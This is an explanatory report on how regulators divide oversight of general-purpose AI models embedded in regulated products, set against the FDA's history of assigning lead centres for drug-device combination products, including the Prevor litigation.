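# Which Regulator Oversees a General-Purpose AI Model Built into Regulated Products

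## One model, many products, and the meaning of regulatory ownership

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks and work inside many products. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known examples. A handful of companies develop these models, and many others build them into their own goods and services, from hospital software to toys.

Governments mostly divide the supervision of products by what the products are for. One sector regulator oversees medical devices, another banks, and another toys, whatever technology is inside. Some jurisdictions, notably the European Union, have added a model-level regulator, which oversees general-purpose models themselves, however they are used. A single model can therefore fall under several sector regulators through the products that contain it, while the company that made it answers to none of them, or only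 to a model-level regulator that doesn't examine those products.

Regulatory "ownership" of a product that contains a general-purpose AI model covers several separate legal powers, and different bodies can hold them. The division of roles in the supply chain helps show why this matters.

### From provider to integrator to deployer

The model provider develops the general-purpose model and supplies it to others. An integrator builds the model into a product and sells that product under its own name. A deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses the finished product. Many integrators never hold a copy of the model. Their software sends text to the provider's computers and receives the answer over the internet, through an application programming interface (API).

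Suppose one provider supplies one model this way to four integrators. The first makes a triage device that questions patients arriving at a hospital and ranks them by urgency. The second sells banks an assistant that reads loan applications and drafts credit assessments. The third makes a talking bear for young children. The fourth offers a consumer chatbot that will discuss any topic, including health.

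Older AI rarely produced this arrangement. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out that the developer of a task-specific system, such as a credit-scoring model, knew its final use and often worked on it with the customer. The provider of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most uses, which matters because liability usually depends on foreseeability. Under the component parts doctrine in American product law, the supplier of a part is liable only if the part is defective, if integration makes it defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in the integration. The rule only works if a court can still tell the part from the product, and Wang and colleagues argue that this becomes hard once an integrator has retrained or adapted a model. They still do not think providers should escape responsibility, because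 providers are few, powerful and in control of the core technology.

Integrators can have the opposite problem, because they may bear responsibility for failures while having little control over the model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) make this observation in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a review of 58 documents on auditing AI as part of a larger system. They cite Belo, an Argentine financial-technology start-up. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, revoked Belo's access without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts and left Belo with only an online form for recourse.

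### Where the model ends and the AI system begins

An AI system is the working application around a model, including its prompts, data sources, safeguards and user interface. It can be hard to tell whether a particular part belongs to the model or the system.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, went through the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found many definitions of an AI system and far fewer of an AI model, several of them circular or inconsistent. Their own proposal for present-day AI is narrow. A model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) and the architecture that determines how the computer applies them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects everything. To place a part,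 one asks whether it is a lasting component and whether it consists of trained parameters. For the triage device the answers come out roughly like this:

| Part of the triage device | Model or system | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Model | Provider |
| Adapter: a small set of extra parameters trained for triage | Model | Whoever trained it, often the integrator |
| System prompt: standing instructions that precede every conversation | System | Integrator |
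| Database of hospital protocols that the software searches | System | Integrator or hospital |
| Filter that blocks unsafe answers | Usually system | Provider or integrator |

Filters are hard to classify. Sun and colleagues generally treat them as system components, but accept that a filter with its own trained parameters may count as a model.

The line between model and product has already mattered in court. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that the model could generate such text anyway, but the court focused on what they had added, including changes to the system prompt and safety settings, and held them responsible. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted the ChatGPT service, but part of its complaint concerned the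 underlying model, which OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, had trained on personal data. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and user controls, and never said publicly whether it had removed the data from earlier training. OpenAI was both provider and integrator. If a separate integrator had owned the chatbot, the order would have fallen on a firm that could not change the training data.

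Commercial practice makes the boundary even less clear. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released healthcare configurations on November 24, 2026 that pair its models with surrounding software for clinical questions and a dedicated index of medical sources for web searches. Under the definition above, such a configuration is already much of an AI system. A triage company that builds on one is buying some of the work that an integrator normally does itself. Sun and colleagues would let companies set the boundary for such bundles by contract wherever they like, provided that some identifiable party bears each duty.

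### One update, four worse products

Suppose the provider updates the model, and the new version is worse at following standing instructions in long conversations. The triage device skips a required question about breathing and ranks a patient too low. The bank's assistant, told to use only the figures in the file, fills in a missing income with a guess. The bear no longer changes the subject when a child asks about matches, and the chatbot suggests a home remedy to someone it should have sent to an emergency department.

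None of the four integrators changed any code. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes this situation, in which a provider's new version changes how a regulated product behaves without any visible change to the product's own software. If the change in behavior is large enough, the maker may have to reassess the product or even notify its regulator.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses two long-established safety engineering terms for linked failures. In a common cause failure, one event, such as a flood, brings down several things at nearly the same time. In a common mode failure, several things fail in the same way at once. The update is a common cause, and the dropped instruction is a common mode. The harms still differ from product to product. In the paper's example, the same humanoid robot needs limits on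 its force in a care home, while in a factory the most important precaution may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. The paper therefore separates "upstream" safety, which concerns what a model can do in general, from "downstream" safety, which concerns a product where it is used.

A higher average benchmark score is poor evidence that a model update improved any particular product. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 benchmark questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the drop in correct answers was statistically significant and at least 20 percentage points. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three benchmarks, yet 8.3% of the instruction-following items became reliably worse. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following average fell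 by 3.9 points. Nearly all of that fall vanished when the scoring allowed small departures in format, so the model had mostly become worse at exact compliance. A person chatting with the model would hardly notice, but a device whose software has to read the reply in a fixed format might well fail. Benchmark questions are not triage interviews, and the study doesn't measure how often a medical product would degrade.

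Those integrators would at least have known that they were switching models. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) explains that a provider can also change the weights, safety policies or serving equipment behind an unchanged interface. Its own experiment is too small to be strong evidence (25 prompts, run by hand a few times each), but the paper also cites Anthropic's account of faults in August 2025, when routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to one Claude model. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fixed a bug that degraded image understanding in two models it had released three days earlier, and advised developers who use image inputs to rerun their evaluations.

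An integrator can protect itself by staying on a fixed version of a model, but only until the developer retires that version. On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, with shorter periods for specialised variants and previews and an exception for safety or compliance concerns. Its schedule nonetheless gives GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027. If a regulator needs longer than the notice period to review a changed product, the maker must choose between selling an unreviewed version and switching the product off.

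### Five powers

To say that a regulator owns the triage device could mean that it holds any of the following powers.

1. Deciding what the product legally is. The same software might be a medical device or a general information service, and the answer often depends on its intended use, meaning the purpose for which the company offers it. This decision usually settles which body holds the other powers.
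2. Approving its sale. Some products need a regulator's consent, or an independent assessor's, before they reach the market. With others the authority steps in only afterwards.
3. Seeing inside the model. This means obtaining test results, training information and records of changes, or access to run tests directly. The provider has these things. The integrator, with whom a sector regulator normally deals, often does not.
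4. Ordering a change or recall. An order to the integrator can take the triage device out of hospitals. Only the provider can undo the update.
5. Receiving incident reports. Whoever receives them sees the harm first, but may see only the harm from one kind of product.

Real legal systems already split these powers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how, under the EU's AI Act, national market surveillance authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models. The paper calls the underlying difficulty the problem of "many hands": responsibility is spread over model providers, system providers and deployers, and each knows things that the others do not. The Italian authority could restrict the ChatGPT service without having approved it. Private companies also hold something like the fourth power. When Anthropic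 cut off Belo, without a regulator having ordered it to, the effect on Belo's product was much like that of a recall.

In one plausible division of powers over the triage device, a medical regulator classifies and approves the device, can recall it, and receives the hospitals' reports, while only a model-level regulator can inspect the model. Both could truthfully claim to own the device. The medical regulator learns that the device is ranking patients too low but cannot find out why. The model-level regulator could find the bad update within days, but nobody has told it about the problem. Complaints about the bear and the loan assistant go to two other offices, where each looks like an isolated defect in a single product.

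### Gaps, duplicative review and regulatory arbitrage

That outcome is a gap, meaning a risk that no regulator has both the authority and the information to address. In the example, the medical regulator can take one device off the market, but the faulty update keeps running in the other three products.

Duplicative review means that two or more regulators examine the same property of the same product without adding protection. It would occur if the medical regulator and the model-level regulator each required the same instruction-following test of the model in the triage device, and neither accepted the other's result. A trial of the device on real emergency patients would not duplicate that test, because it examines a different property. Wang and colleagues go further and argue that evaluating a model apart from its use cannot adequately reveal concrete harms. If they are right, much of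 what companies might call duplication does not meet this definition.

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging a product, its claims or its corporate structure so that lighter rules apply. The triage company could rename its software a "health companion" and sell it to the public as a chatbot without changing the model or the questions users are asked. Wang and colleagues describe a precedent in farming, where EU rules on genetically modified crops covered one laboratory technique, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may carry comparable or greater risks.

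Reducing one of these failures can worsen another. Giving more regulators authority over the model closes gaps but invites duplication, while a sharp line between remits reduces duplication but lets companies position their products on the side they prefer. Sun and colleagues expect an unclear boundary between model and system to produce duplicated burdens and enforcement gaps at the same time. That seems right, because two authorities can both claim the easy part of a product while neither accepts responsibility for the hard part.

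### Why combination products are a useful comparison

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem for decades. It reviews drugs, medical devices and biological products in separate centres, but some products, such as an artery-widening stent with a drug coating, belong to more than one. US law calls these combination products. The FDA assigns each one a lead centre, based on which part of the product contributes most to its intended effect, and the lead can consult the others. This has produced a long record of one office taking primary responsibility for products that several offices each understand only in part. The comparison is limited, however, because the FDA's centres all belong to one agency, whereas the regulators of the triage device, the loan assistant and the bear do not. An AI supplier can also change a model overnight in products already in use,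 while the supplier of a stent's coating cannot change it in patients who already have the stent.

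## How the FDA chooses a lead centre for combined drugs, devices and biologics

The FDA's three reviewing centres are the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, the Center for Devices and Radiological Health, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, which handles products such as vaccines and blood. For decades the FDA had no general rule for a product that fell under two of them. Congress and the FDA developed the present rule in steps between 1990 and 2005, each time addressing something the previous step had left undone.

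### Before 1990: separate routes and case-by-case decisions

A product's centre matters because drugs, devices and biologics each have their own approval route. *The Office of Combination Products* (Schillinger, 2005), a history written at Harvard, describes these routes. The maker of a new drug needs permission to begin human trials, then files a new drug application with data from two human trials showing that the drug is safe and effective. Devices fall into three classes. Most of the simplest need no advance clearance, a middle group usually has to show only "substantial equivalence" to an earlier device, and the riskiest need full premarket approval. Between 1976 and 1991, more than 98% of new devices took the equivalence route. To get a licence for a biological product, its maker must show that it is safe, pure and potent.

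Even full premarket approval for a device is faster and cheaper than a new drug application. A company with a borderline product therefore had good reason to want the FDA to treat it as a device.

The drug and device laws of 1938 and 1976 made no provision for products that fell into more than one category, so the FDA decided case by case. In 1979 it gave its biologics bureau the lead over devices that process or administer biological products. A year later it gave the device bureau the lead over biological diagnostic tests performed outside the body. In 1990 it moved one kind of hepatitis B test from device to biologics regulation because the test was by then used mainly to screen blood for transfusion.

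The bureaus signed a working agreement in 1982 to reduce repeated and conflicting reviews, but manufacturers still complained of delay. In October 1990 a Senate committee acknowledged that existing law made it hard to tell which office had jurisdiction over a combined product. A company could also have to seek clearance from both drug and device reviewers for the same product.

### 1990: one centre in the lead

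Before Congress settled on lead centres, it considered a bill, introduced by Senator Edward Kennedy in August 1990, that would have given each combination product a single approval route. If a product worked mainly as a device, neither the product nor any part of it would have counted as a drug for approval purposes. Two months later, the committee softened this approach by giving "primary jurisdiction" to the centre responsible for the product's main effect. Schillinger points out that this left room for the other centres to contribute.

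The U.S. Congress enacted the softer version as section 16 of the Safe Medical Devices Act (*Public Law 101-629*, 1990). The section required the health secretary, whose department includes the FDA, to determine the "primary mode of action" of each combination product. If the product acted primarily as a drug, the FDA's drug reviewers would have primary jurisdiction. Device and biologics reviewers would likewise have primary jurisdiction over products that acted primarily as devices or biological products. The FDA could still use any of its other resources to review the product adequately. The provision is now section 503(g) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US statute on drugs and devices.

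The same section changed two definitions that would otherwise have been obstacles. Until 1990 the legal definition of a drug excluded devices, and Congress deleted that exclusion. Congress also narrowed the rule that a device could not achieve "any of its principal" purposes through chemical action in the body. The revised rule covered only the device's "primary" purpose, so a product could serve another purpose chemically and still count as a device.

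The Act supplied the missing general rule without lowering the standard of evidence. The Senate committee warned that a maker would still have to provide the same safety and effectiveness data for each component. But Congress did not define "primary mode of action" or specify who inside the FDA would choose the lead centre or how a company could request a decision. It gave the FDA a year to write the procedures.

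### 1991: a procedure, and agreements between the centres

The FDA issued its regulations in November 1991. *Product Jurisdiction* (2001), in the Code of Federal Regulations, shows them much as they stood for the next decade. The FDA made its Ombudsman the "product jurisdiction officer", who names the lead centre, and created a formal application called a Request for Designation. The procedure covered any medical product whose centre was unclear or in dispute, even if it was not a combination.

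The regulations also defined "combination product". The parts may form a single article, like a prefilled syringe, or come in one package, like a first-aid kit with bandages and antibiotic ointment. They may also be sold separately, if each is labelled for use with the other. The FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions About Combination Products* gives the example of a light-activated drug and the laser that activates it.

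The FDA regulates a syringe sold empty, for use with unspecified drugs, as a device rather than a combination product. The combination rules cover a component only when it is tied to a particular drug, device or biologic. A component that many companies can use for many purposes, such as a general-purpose AI model, therefore stays outside these rules until a company builds it into a specific product.

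In addition to the regulations, each pair of centres signed an agreement assigning familiar types of product in advance, so that companies with ordinary products would not need individual rulings. The drug and device centres agreed that the drug centre would handle devices sold already filled with the drug they delivered, while the device centre would handle devices containing a drug that aided the device's own function. The drug and biologics centres divided many of their products by class of substance, with antibiotics and hormones going to the drug centre and vaccines to the biologics centre.

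These agreements were non-binding guidance. They described the products of 1991, and some of their categories were so broad that the recommended centre could be wrong for an individual product.

### 2002: an office to keep joint reviews moving

By the mid-1990s a company could find out which centre would lead, but getting two centres to work together was harder. In 1995 the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, arguing for a new campus, told a House subcommittee that combination products were delayed unnecessarily because the review staff were scattered among many buildings. C. Boyden Gray, chairman of the advocacy group Citizens for a Sound Economy, replied that too few products involved more than one centre to justify the expense.

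Interviews with reviewers provided stronger evidence. In 2002 a new FDA programme for combination products interviewed about 25 reviewers from all three centres. Schillinger reports that they often felt pressed to finish a review within their own centre rather than spend time consulting another. Some did not know how to contact another centre properly, and no centre could track a product electronically through the others' systems. When a product failed after sale, it was not always clear which centre was responsible. The interviews cannot measure how common these problems were, but they do show that the problems arose after the FDA had chosen a lead centre.

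In 2001, Stephen Northrup of the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, an industry group, told a House committee that the FDA needed a small office with the authority to decide how to review each combination product and to coordinate the centres. Congress adopted the idea in the *Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act of 2002*, which gave the FDA 60 days to set up the office. According to the FDA's (2004) list of the law's requirements, the agency established the Office of Combination Products on December 24, one day before the deadline.

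The office took over the Ombudsman's role of assigning products. It also monitors consultations between centres, handles disputes about late reviews and reports to Congress every year. It can press a slow centre, but it does not review applications and cannot overrule the centre's judgment. A company that disagrees with the scientific outcome has to appeal through the lead centre's own channels.

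In June 2003 the FDA also moved responsibility for many therapeutic biological products, including monoclonal antibodies, from its biologics centre to its drug centre. A cancer drug attached to an antibody was still legally a combination product, but one centre now reviewed both parts. Combining responsibilities in this way removes the need to choose a lead centre, though it is practical only where one organisation can hold both kinds of expertise.

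### 2005: a definition of primary mode of action

For fifteen years companies had to identify a product's primary mode of action without an official definition. The FDA admitted that its decisions could look unpredictable, especially when it sent two slightly different products to different centres. Some products also had two unrelated effects, neither of which was obviously the main one.

The FDA answered both complaints with a test, set out in a rule that it published in August 2005 and that took effect that November. It explained its reasoning in the Federal Register, in *Definition of Primary Mode of Action of a Combination Product* (2005).

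1. Identify the mode of action of each part, meaning the way in which it achieves its intended therapeutic effect. A part that works by means of a vaccine, blood, a virus or a similar substance has a biological mode of action. If it has no biological mode, meets the legal definition of a device and does not achieve its primary purposes through chemical action in the body or by being metabolised, it has a device mode. A part with neither of these modes that meets the legal definition of a drug has a drug mode.
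2. Choose the one mode of action that should do most to produce the therapeutic effects for which the whole product is intended. The centre responsible for that kind of article leads.
3. If nobody can make that choice with reasonable certainty, look for other combination products that raise similar questions of safety and effectiveness as a whole. The centre that regulates them leads.
4. If there are no such products, identify the most significant safety and effectiveness questions that the new product raises. The centre with the most expertise in those questions leads.

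The order of questions in step 1 matters because the statutory definition of a drug is broad enough to cover devices and biological products too. If the FDA asked only which definitions a part met, nearly every part would have a drug mode of action, and the comparison in step 2 would be useless.

"Therapeutic" also has a broad definition here, covering diagnosis, prevention and any intended effect on the body's structure or function. One commenter worried that the word would bias assignments toward the drug centre, because people use it mostly about drugs. The FDA kept the word and relied on the broad definition to remove the bias.

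Step 2 depends heavily on intended use. The FDA considers what the whole product is for, what each part contributes, how long each contribution lasts, and any available data. The same physical product can have different lead centres for different uses. The FDA accepted this result but promised to limit the inconvenience.

Another commenter feared that "reasonable certainty" was open to abuse. The FDA explained that knowledgeable experts should not be in doubt about the answer, given the information available when it makes the assignment. Companies usually ask early in development, when there may be little clinical data, so a product could go to steps 3 and 4 because nobody has yet measured how much each part contributes.

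The FDA does not directly consider risk in step 2, where it identifies which component does the most good. If a component supplied a small share of the benefit but most of the danger, the centre that understands it best would still not lead. The Federal Register notice states, for instance, that whether the drug is an old generic makes no difference to the primary mode of action. That can matter at step 4, where the FDA may also consider whether a device has a novel design or serious ways of failing, whether a drug has a narrow margin between a helpful and a harmful dose, and which component poses the greater risk.

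This may be the most important feature of the test for AI. The benefit of the triage device described earlier is medical, but much of its risk may come from the general-purpose model inside it. Step 2 would therefore point to the medical regulator, while step 4 might point to whichever regulator understands the model.

Most of the 17 stakeholders who commented on the draft supported it at least in part. One wanted the FDA to withdraw the draft, partly because steps 3 and 4 are not in the statute. The FDA replied that it had to assign every product to a lead centre, including the few whose main action even the developer could not identify.

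The rule probably changed few outcomes. The FDA had reviewed the vast majority of its earlier decisions and found that the new definition would not have altered them. The rule did give companies an account of how the FDA had been deciding, which they could use to predict later decisions. Congress has since put the core of the definition into section 503(g).

### A coated stent and a medicated contact lens

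After doctors implant a stent, a small scaffold, in an artery, new tissue can grow around it and narrow the artery again (restenosis). A drug-eluting stent has a coating that slowly releases a drug to prevent this.

The stent has a device mode of action because it physically holds the vessel open, and the coating has a drug mode of action. At step 2, the FDA judged that the scaffold makes the larger contribution, with the drug playing a secondary role by making the bare stent safer or more effective. The device centre therefore leads, and steps 3 and 4 are not needed.

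This was a hypothetical example in the 2005 rule, but the FDA had already reasoned the same way about real stents. According to its *Jurisdictional Update* on the subject, the FDA received several requests concerning coated stents. Some of the drugs were ingredients of products already approved for other uses, and others had not yet been approved. As one would expect from a test based on benefit, a drug's novelty did not move the product to the drug centre. This left the device centre in charge of a product containing a drug that the drug centre might never have reviewed.

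The contact lens is harder to assign. It corrects the wearer's vision and also releases a drug into the eye to treat glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The drug can reach the eye without the lens, but combining them simplifies the daily routine of a patient who needs both. At step 2 the FDA could not rank the two effects because neither assists the other.

At step 3 the FDA looked for an existing combination product that raised similar questions as a whole. In the example, nobody had yet submitted a product that both corrected vision and treated glaucoma. The device centre already regulated corrective lenses and the drug centre already regulated glaucoma drugs, but experience with the separate parts is not enough for this step.

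That left step 4. The FDA considered the questions about the lens fairly routine and those about the drug's chemistry, manufacture and clinical performance more significant. The drug centre also had experience with other drugs delivered through contact lenses, so it would lead.

The FDA then imagined a second company asking about an essentially identical lens. The two effects are still no easier to rank, so step 2 fails again, but step 3 now assigns the lens to the drug centre because that centre already regulates the first lens, which is a comparable product. A judgment about expertise therefore becomes a precedent. This makes later decisions quick and consistent, but it also gives the first decision a good deal of weight, even if the questions that seemed most difficult then have since become routine.

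Other examples in the Federal Register notice show how products that look alike can end up in different places.

| Hypothetical product | What decides the assignment | Lead centre |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted disc that slowly releases a cancer drug at the site of a tumour | Step 2: the drug prevents the tumour from returning | Drugs |
| Implant that blocks a tumour's blood supply and is coated with a cancer drug | Step 2: data indicate that the blockage alone works much better than the drug alone | Devices |
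| Scaffold seeded with a patient's own cells to replace an organ | Step 2: the cells form the working tissue | Biologics |
| Spinal implant that also releases a painkiller | Step 4: the implant's strength, wear and performance raise the most significant questions | Devices |

The disc and the tumour-blocking implant both sit in the body and release a cancer drug, but they have different lead centres. The FDA added that it might also assign the tumour-blocking implant to the drug centre if its maker changed the drug or the intended use.

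### Asking for a decision

A company that thinks its product's assignment is obvious can go straight to the centre it expects to lead. If the assignment is unclear or disputed, the company can file a Request for Designation, preferably before it files any application to test or sell the product. The FDA's *How to Write a Request for Designation (RFD)* (2011) explains what a request involves.

The request, including attachments, must fit in 15 pages, not counting copies of hard-to-find published literature. The company describes what the product contains, how it will be made, what it is for, and the dose and length of use for patients. It summarises its tests so far and describes similar products and their regulatory status. It must also identify any component the FDA has already approved, name the company behind that component, and report any discussions or agreements about using it in the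 new product.

In the main part of the request, the company lists every known mode of action, explains which one it considers primary and why, and recommends a lead centre. If it cannot identify a primary mode with reasonable certainty, it must base its recommendation on steps 3 and 4.

The Office of Combination Products has five working days to check that the request is complete. If it is, the office files it, and the FDA has 60 calendar days from the filing date to issue a letter of designation. If the FDA misses that deadline, the company's own recommendation becomes the designation. The 1991 regulations already contained this rule, and Congress wrote it into statute in *Public Law 105-115* (1997). The rule remains in the version of the regulation that FindLaw publishes.

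The default prevents a product from sitting indefinitely between centres while they argue. In principle, it also allows regulatory arbitrage, since a company could recommend whichever centre it expects to be more lenient and hope that the FDA runs out of time. However, the company must give its reasons in writing, and the FDA can later move the product without the company's consent to protect public health or for other compelling reasons. In that case, the FDA must give 30 days' notice and allow the company to object.

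A company that disagrees with the decision can ask for reconsideration within 15 days. Its request may not exceed five pages or include new information, and the FDA has 15 days to respond. A company with new data can file a new request for designation instead. Companies can also seek informal advice through a Pre-Request for Designation, but that advice does not bind the FDA.

A formal designation covers only the product the company described. If the intended use or a component changes, or if new information shows that the product works differently, the FDA may need to decide again. This causes little trouble when components are stable, but it would be much more awkward for a product whose AI model can change several times a year.

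### What the lead centre does, and what the consulted centre does

The lead centre has primary responsibility for the combination product before and after it goes on sale. The manufacturer normally sends it a single application, of the type that centre usually handles, with information about every part of the product. The maker of a drug-coated stent, for example, files a device application with the device centre and includes data on the drug.

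The consulted centre supplies expertise that the lead lacks. For the spinal implant, the FDA expected the device centre to lead because of the implant's mechanical performance, but to consult or collaborate with the drug centre on the painkiller's safety and effectiveness. According to a 2008 article in CIToday, a cardiology magazine, the device centre also led the reviews of actual stents, with important consultation from the drug centre.

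Consultation can be quite informal. The 1991 agreement between the drug and biologics centres distinguished it from "collaborative review", in which the second centre had to reach a definitive conclusion on its part of the product, and that conclusion went into the official record. The lead centre still held jurisdiction over the whole product. The difference affects accountability because an outsider can later see what a collaborating centre concluded, while informal advice may leave much less of a record.

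The FDA uses a product's primary mode of action only to choose the lead centre, not to decide which legal requirements apply. One commenter on the 2005 rule wanted the primary mode of action to determine both, so that a product led by the device centre would face only device law, but the FDA refused. Its regulations expressly allow it to require separate applications for separate parts where appropriate. The FDA has since written specific rules for combination products on manufacturing standards and on reporting harm after sale.

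Choosing a lead centre cannot give the FDA authority it lacks, so the agency must already have jurisdiction over the whole product. In 1996 the FDA classified cigarettes as combination products, treating nicotine as the drug and the cigarette as the device that delivers it, but the Supreme Court held that Congress had not given the agency power over tobacco.

The FDA also applies this arrangement one product at a time, which a commenter on the 2005 rule said could cause problems for shared components. If several drug makers combine one company's innovative delivery device with their own drugs, the drug centre might lead on all of the products but assign them to different divisions, according to the drug. Those divisions could then impose conflicting requirements for testing or labelling the same device. The FDA replied in the Federal Register notice that its written procedure for consultation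 between centres would help to keep the divisions consistent. That may well help, but it still relies on each division to consult, and it gives no one the task of reviewing the device once for all of them.

A supplier can give the FDA trade secrets about such a component in a master file, which the product maker cannot read. With a letter from the supplier, the maker can then rely on the file in its application, whichever of the three centres holds it. The FDA says the supplier should keep the file up to date.

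## What lead assignment solved and what it left in dispute

In the United States, the FDA now assigns combination products to a lead centre easily and on time, and companies seldom need a formal ruling. Consultation between the centres is slower, and disputes over whether a product or one of its parts is a drug or a device still go to court.

### Prompt designations, late advice

The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024) lists 11 formal designations by the Office of Combination Products. All 11 met the 60-day deadline. Five were for combination products, and the other six were for products the office classified simply as drugs or biologics.

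That record looks a little less impressive given that the office starts counting days only when it accepts a request as complete. Of the 48 requests that arrived during the year, 34 lacked the information the office needed, and companies withdrew another five. The median decision took 60 days, so the office tends to use all the time it has before the company's recommendation takes effect by default. Informal requests have no such default, and the office answered 74% of those within its 60-day goal. Companies can attach much more material to an informal request, which may explain some of the difference.

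The best evidence that the system works is that companies rarely need a formal ruling. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, the FDA received 3,207 new applications for combination products and formally designated only 19 products. One product can generate several applications, so the comparison is rough, but most companies evidently know which centre will lead. Those that are unsure usually ask informally. *Assessment of Combination Product Review Practices in PDUFA VI* (2020), which the FDA commissioned from Eastern Research Group as part of an agreement on drug application fees, covered a sample of 46 informal requests and three formal ones. Companies liked talking to the FDA during the informal process, although some held back information that might not support the answer they wanted.

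The work that follows a designation falls unevenly on the three centres, as the FDA's figures for 2024 show.

| Centre | Share of 645 new applications | Consultations it requested | Consultations it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 67% | 707 | 372 |
| Biologics | 21% | 95 | 16 |
| Devices | 11% | 360 | 770 |

The device centre received about one in nine new applications but two-thirds of the year's 1,162 consultations. Consultations also cover changes to older products and problems after sale, so the two figures do not describe exactly the same files. Most of the requests came from the drug centre, often about the engineering of an injector or other delivery device. A body with rare expertise can thus spend much of its time on products whose review another body leads.

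Eastern Research Group examined 86 requests that the drug centre had sent to the device centre, which finished 34% of them by the requested date. The drug centre caused part of the delay, since it sent only 56% of the requests within the recommended period and sent some to the wrong group. Device reviewers also had trouble opening the drug centre's databases, and some deadlines were unreasonably short. The consultants still judged the process "fundamentally sound" because the lead centre got the expertise it needed.

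The reviewers the FDA interviewed in 2002 had described much the same difficulties. An internal FDA study in 2015, quoted in MD+DI's *FDA to Improve Combination Product Review Process*, also found that lead centres did not pay for the time other centres' staff spent on consultations. A consulted centre therefore had to fit the work around its own reviews.

A review can still finish on time when advice arrives late. Among combination products submitted in fiscal year 2023, the FDA met its review goal for all 38 that used the device equivalence route, 96% of the 23 standard new drug applications, and 82% of the 11 priority drug applications. No company filed a formal dispute about a slow review in 2024, although the office answered 270 requests for help with particular products before approval.

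### What the label is worth

Companies care about classification mainly because the drug route usually costs more and requires more evidence. The clearest figures come from *Genus Medical Technologies LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021), a decision by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a barium drink for X-ray examinations. Genus, which makes the drink, estimated that clearance as a device would cost about $60,000, while approval as a drug would cost more than $500,000, plus more than $186,000 a year to keep the product on sale. These are a litigant's own estimates, but the court accepted that the same product costs more on average to develop and sell as a drug than as a device.

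Application fees account for part of the gap. Fierce Biotech reported that in fiscal year 2015 the FDA charged $5,018 to review a device under the equivalence route and $2.34 million for a new drug application. A new drug also needs more evidence, which adds to the cost, although a drug similar enough to an approved one may qualify for an abbreviated application. After approval, the two routes have separate rules for registration, inspections and reports of harm.

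A wrong classification can therefore be expensive for a small company even if the FDA would eventually approve its product by either route.

### Prevor: how much chemistry makes a drug?

Diphoterine Skin Wash is a liquid in an aerosol can for factory workers splashed with acids or other corrosive chemicals. It rinses the chemical off the skin and neutralises it. In August 2009 its French maker, Prevor, asked the FDA to confirm that the product was a device. Prevor estimated that rinsing provided about 90% of the effect and neutralisation about 10%.

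Everyone agreed that the can was a device, but they disputed whether the liquid was a device or a drug. By law, a product is not a device if it achieves its "primary intended purposes" through chemical action in or on the body. If the liquid was a device, the whole product was too, because two devices do not make a combination product. If it was a drug, the product was a combination, and the drug centre would almost certainly lead, since the can only delivers the liquid.

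The FDA decided that the liquid was a drug because it achieved its purposes "at least in part" through chemical action. Prevor appealed within the agency, lost after 13 months, and sued. In *Prevor v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2012), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the FDA had in effect added words to the statute, so that almost any chemical contribution could turn a device into a drug. She also found that the agency had failed to explain why it regulated a similar product, a skin decontamination lotion, as a device.

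The FDA reconsidered and reached the same result in May 2013 by a different argument. It held that the wash had a single purpose, to prevent or reduce chemical burns, and that the liquid was a drug because chemical action "meaningfully contributes" to that purpose. The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that supported Prevor in court, warned in its statement *WLF Seeks to Overturn “Do Over” FDA Ruling* (2014) that this approach could turn many existing devices into drugs.

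In *Prevor v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2014), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Collyer rejected the new standard as well. She reasoned that Congress had written "achieve", and something can contribute to a result without achieving it. She accepted the FDA's description of the wash's purpose, which came from Prevor's own request, and its explanation for treating the lotion differently. She also refused to declare the wash a device, because classification was the FDA's job, and sent the case back to the agency.

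In *Diphoterine® Skin Wash, Request for Designation* (2015), a letter to Prevor's lawyers, the FDA dropped "meaningfully contributes" and found for a third time that the liquid was a drug. The agency had not yet reviewed whether the wash worked, so it asked how the liquid would prevent burns if it did. It based part of its answer on a comparison with emergency showers, which Prevor had said its product could replace. A portable shower must deliver at least 20 gallons of water a minute for 15 minutes. Prevor's largest canister held five litres, a little over one gallon, and released it as a mist. The FDA concluded that if so little liquid could prevent a burn, neutralisation must be responsible, and it gave the drug centre the lead.

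Prevor won in court twice, but the lead centre stayed the same. The FDA's third explanation was much better than its first, and other companies gained a ruling that a helpful chemical effect is not enough to make a product a drug. This took almost five and a half years.

### Genus: may the FDA choose between two definitions?

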